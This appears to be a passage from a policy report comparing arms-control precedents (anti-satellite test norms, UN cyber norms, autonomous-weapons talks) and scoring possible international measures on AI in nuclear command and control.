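No state is known to have carried out another destructive test in the two years after the vote. This is weak evidence that the norm worked, because such tests were already rare. China, the United States, India and Russia carried out one each between 2007 and 2021, or four in fifteen years. If tests happened at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in two years would be e^(−2 × 4/15), or about 59%, even without a norm. The chance of seeing none in four years would be 34%. The chance would fall below 5% only after more than eleven years without a test, and about that much time passed between the American and Indian tests, before the vote.

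### Conduct in cyberspace

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace in peacetime. One is that states should not knowingly damage critical infrastructure that serves another country's public. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling on all members to follow the norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denies such accusations.

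More violations followed, including the NotPetya malware, which spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017 and caused about $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. The United States, the United Kingdom and several allies blamed Russia. In 2021 UN members reaffirmed the norms by consensus. In February 2022, an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Western governments again blamed Russia.

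The norms gave these governments a common standard to cite when they jointly accused Russia. There is little sign that this changed Russian behaviour. Investigators need weeks or months to trace an attack, the accused government can deny it, and a successful attack gives only one side an advantage. A promise not to interfere with nuclear command would face the same difficulties, although fear of provoking a nuclear response gives states a reason for restraint that they lack with an ordinary power grid.

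Russia joined the consensus in 2015 and again in 2021. A vote by every nuclear-armed state for the next UN text on AI in nuclear command would not show that any of them had changed its systems.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The closest precedent in subject matter is the UN debate on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human action. In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, decided to discuss autonomous weapons, and meetings began the next year. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. They have not agreed on any binding rule for autonomous weapons.

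Many states support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a large majority for the resolution in the General Assembly. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports that 98 states were in favour of one halfway through the Convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. But any of the Convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

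The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November after overnight talks. Its president, Julien Thoni, said the parties had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The parties settled on "elaborate" because some governments had objected to "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), former IAEA official Tariq Rauf says that the mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and that a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed at Russia's insistence. Russia had also blocked the opening session in a dispute over the EU's right to speak, so the delegates met informally all week.

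The text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and noted that armies already use the technology in battle. But the United States and Russia have now accepted a process meant to produce a text. Thoni expects the process to determine which autonomous weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it only requires states to regulate. If the parties do so by the end of 2028, the talks will have taken fifteen years.

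Supporters of a ban could also negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, without the states that oppose a ban, as was done for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Rauf thinks they are increasingly prepared to do so if the next two years produce no results. Such a treaty could have strong rules, but the major military powers probably wouldn't join. Those powers do take part in the Convention's talks, but because decisions there require consensus, they can weaken every sentence of the text.

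Diplomats working on AI in nuclear command have the same choice of forums, but their task is somewhat easier if they seek only a ban on automatic launch. Armies want many kinds of autonomous weapons because they are useful in conventional wars, while few governments appear to want a machine that can start a nuclear war.

### How AI in nuclear command compares

Four conditions appear to have mattered in these cases: the states whose behaviour was at issue supported the measure, others could see whether they complied, each side benefited from compliance, and complying revealed few secrets. The table roughly scores each condition from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

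| Measure | Support from key states | Visible conduct | Mutual benefit | Low cost in secrecy | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea (1972) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Fewer incidents, though dangerous flights returned |
| US-Soviet launch notices (1988) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Still working |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit (1963) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Became a treaty |
| India-Pakistan lists (1988) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Exchanged every year, completeness disputed |
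| Hague Code (2002) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 145 members, China absent |
| Anti-satellite tests (2022) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Too early to tell |
| US-Soviet accidents agreement (1971) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | No known notice of the main false alarms |
| Biological weapons returns (1987) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | About half report, Soviet returns false |
| Cyber norms (2015) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Repeated violations |
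| Autonomous weapons talks (2013) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No binding rule |

The scores are judgements made with the results already known, and adding them up treats the conditions as equally important, so a difference of one point means nothing. The scores also favour measures whose success is easy to observe, such as an annual meeting of admirals, which leaves a record. The 1971 agreement may have prevented a disaster that nobody has written about, and its score would not reflect that.

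The legally binding measures did better than most of the others, but this may have little to do with their legal force. Each was an agreement between two rivals who both wanted it. The Biological Weapons Convention is also legally binding, yet the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale.

AI in nuclear command gets very different scores depending on what governments try to agree on:

| Possible measure | Support from key states | Visible conduct | Mutual benefit | Low cost in secrecy | Total |
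|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices of AI-related false alarms | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| No automatic launch | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Limits on decision support | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A rule against automatic launch has only partial support. Most of the nine nuclear-armed states accept human control in some form, but none voted for Resolution 80/23. Incident notices also have only partial support, because the planned US-Chinese channel may not cover warning systems. No nuclear-armed state has offered to accept international limits on decision-support systems.

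The main weakness is that other states can see little of the relevant conduct, as was true of the 1971 duty to report what a warning system has detected. Notices do slightly better because a false alarm may lead to troop movements that satellites can see and the sender can explain.

The main strength is that both sides benefit. Neither side gains if the other starts a war by mistake, just as neither gained from collisions at sea. The benefit is less clear for decision support, since each military hopes its own tools will be better than its rival's.

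How much secret information a measure exposes depends on how much detail governments demand. A promise not to automate launches reveals no secrets, but any proof that a state is keeping it would. An incident notice can leave out the sensor and software involved, much as launch notices under the 1988 US-Soviet agreement leave out a submarine's exact position. Nobody has proposed an equally simple way to protect secrets about AI used for decision support.

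By these scores, the two more promising measures resemble the 1971 agreement, which the superpowers signed readily but which left almost no public record. The United States and the Soviet Union benefited much more from launch notices, which each could check against its own satellite data. Diplomatic pressure may raise the score for support by winning over more nuclear-armed states, but visibility depends on how governments design the measure.
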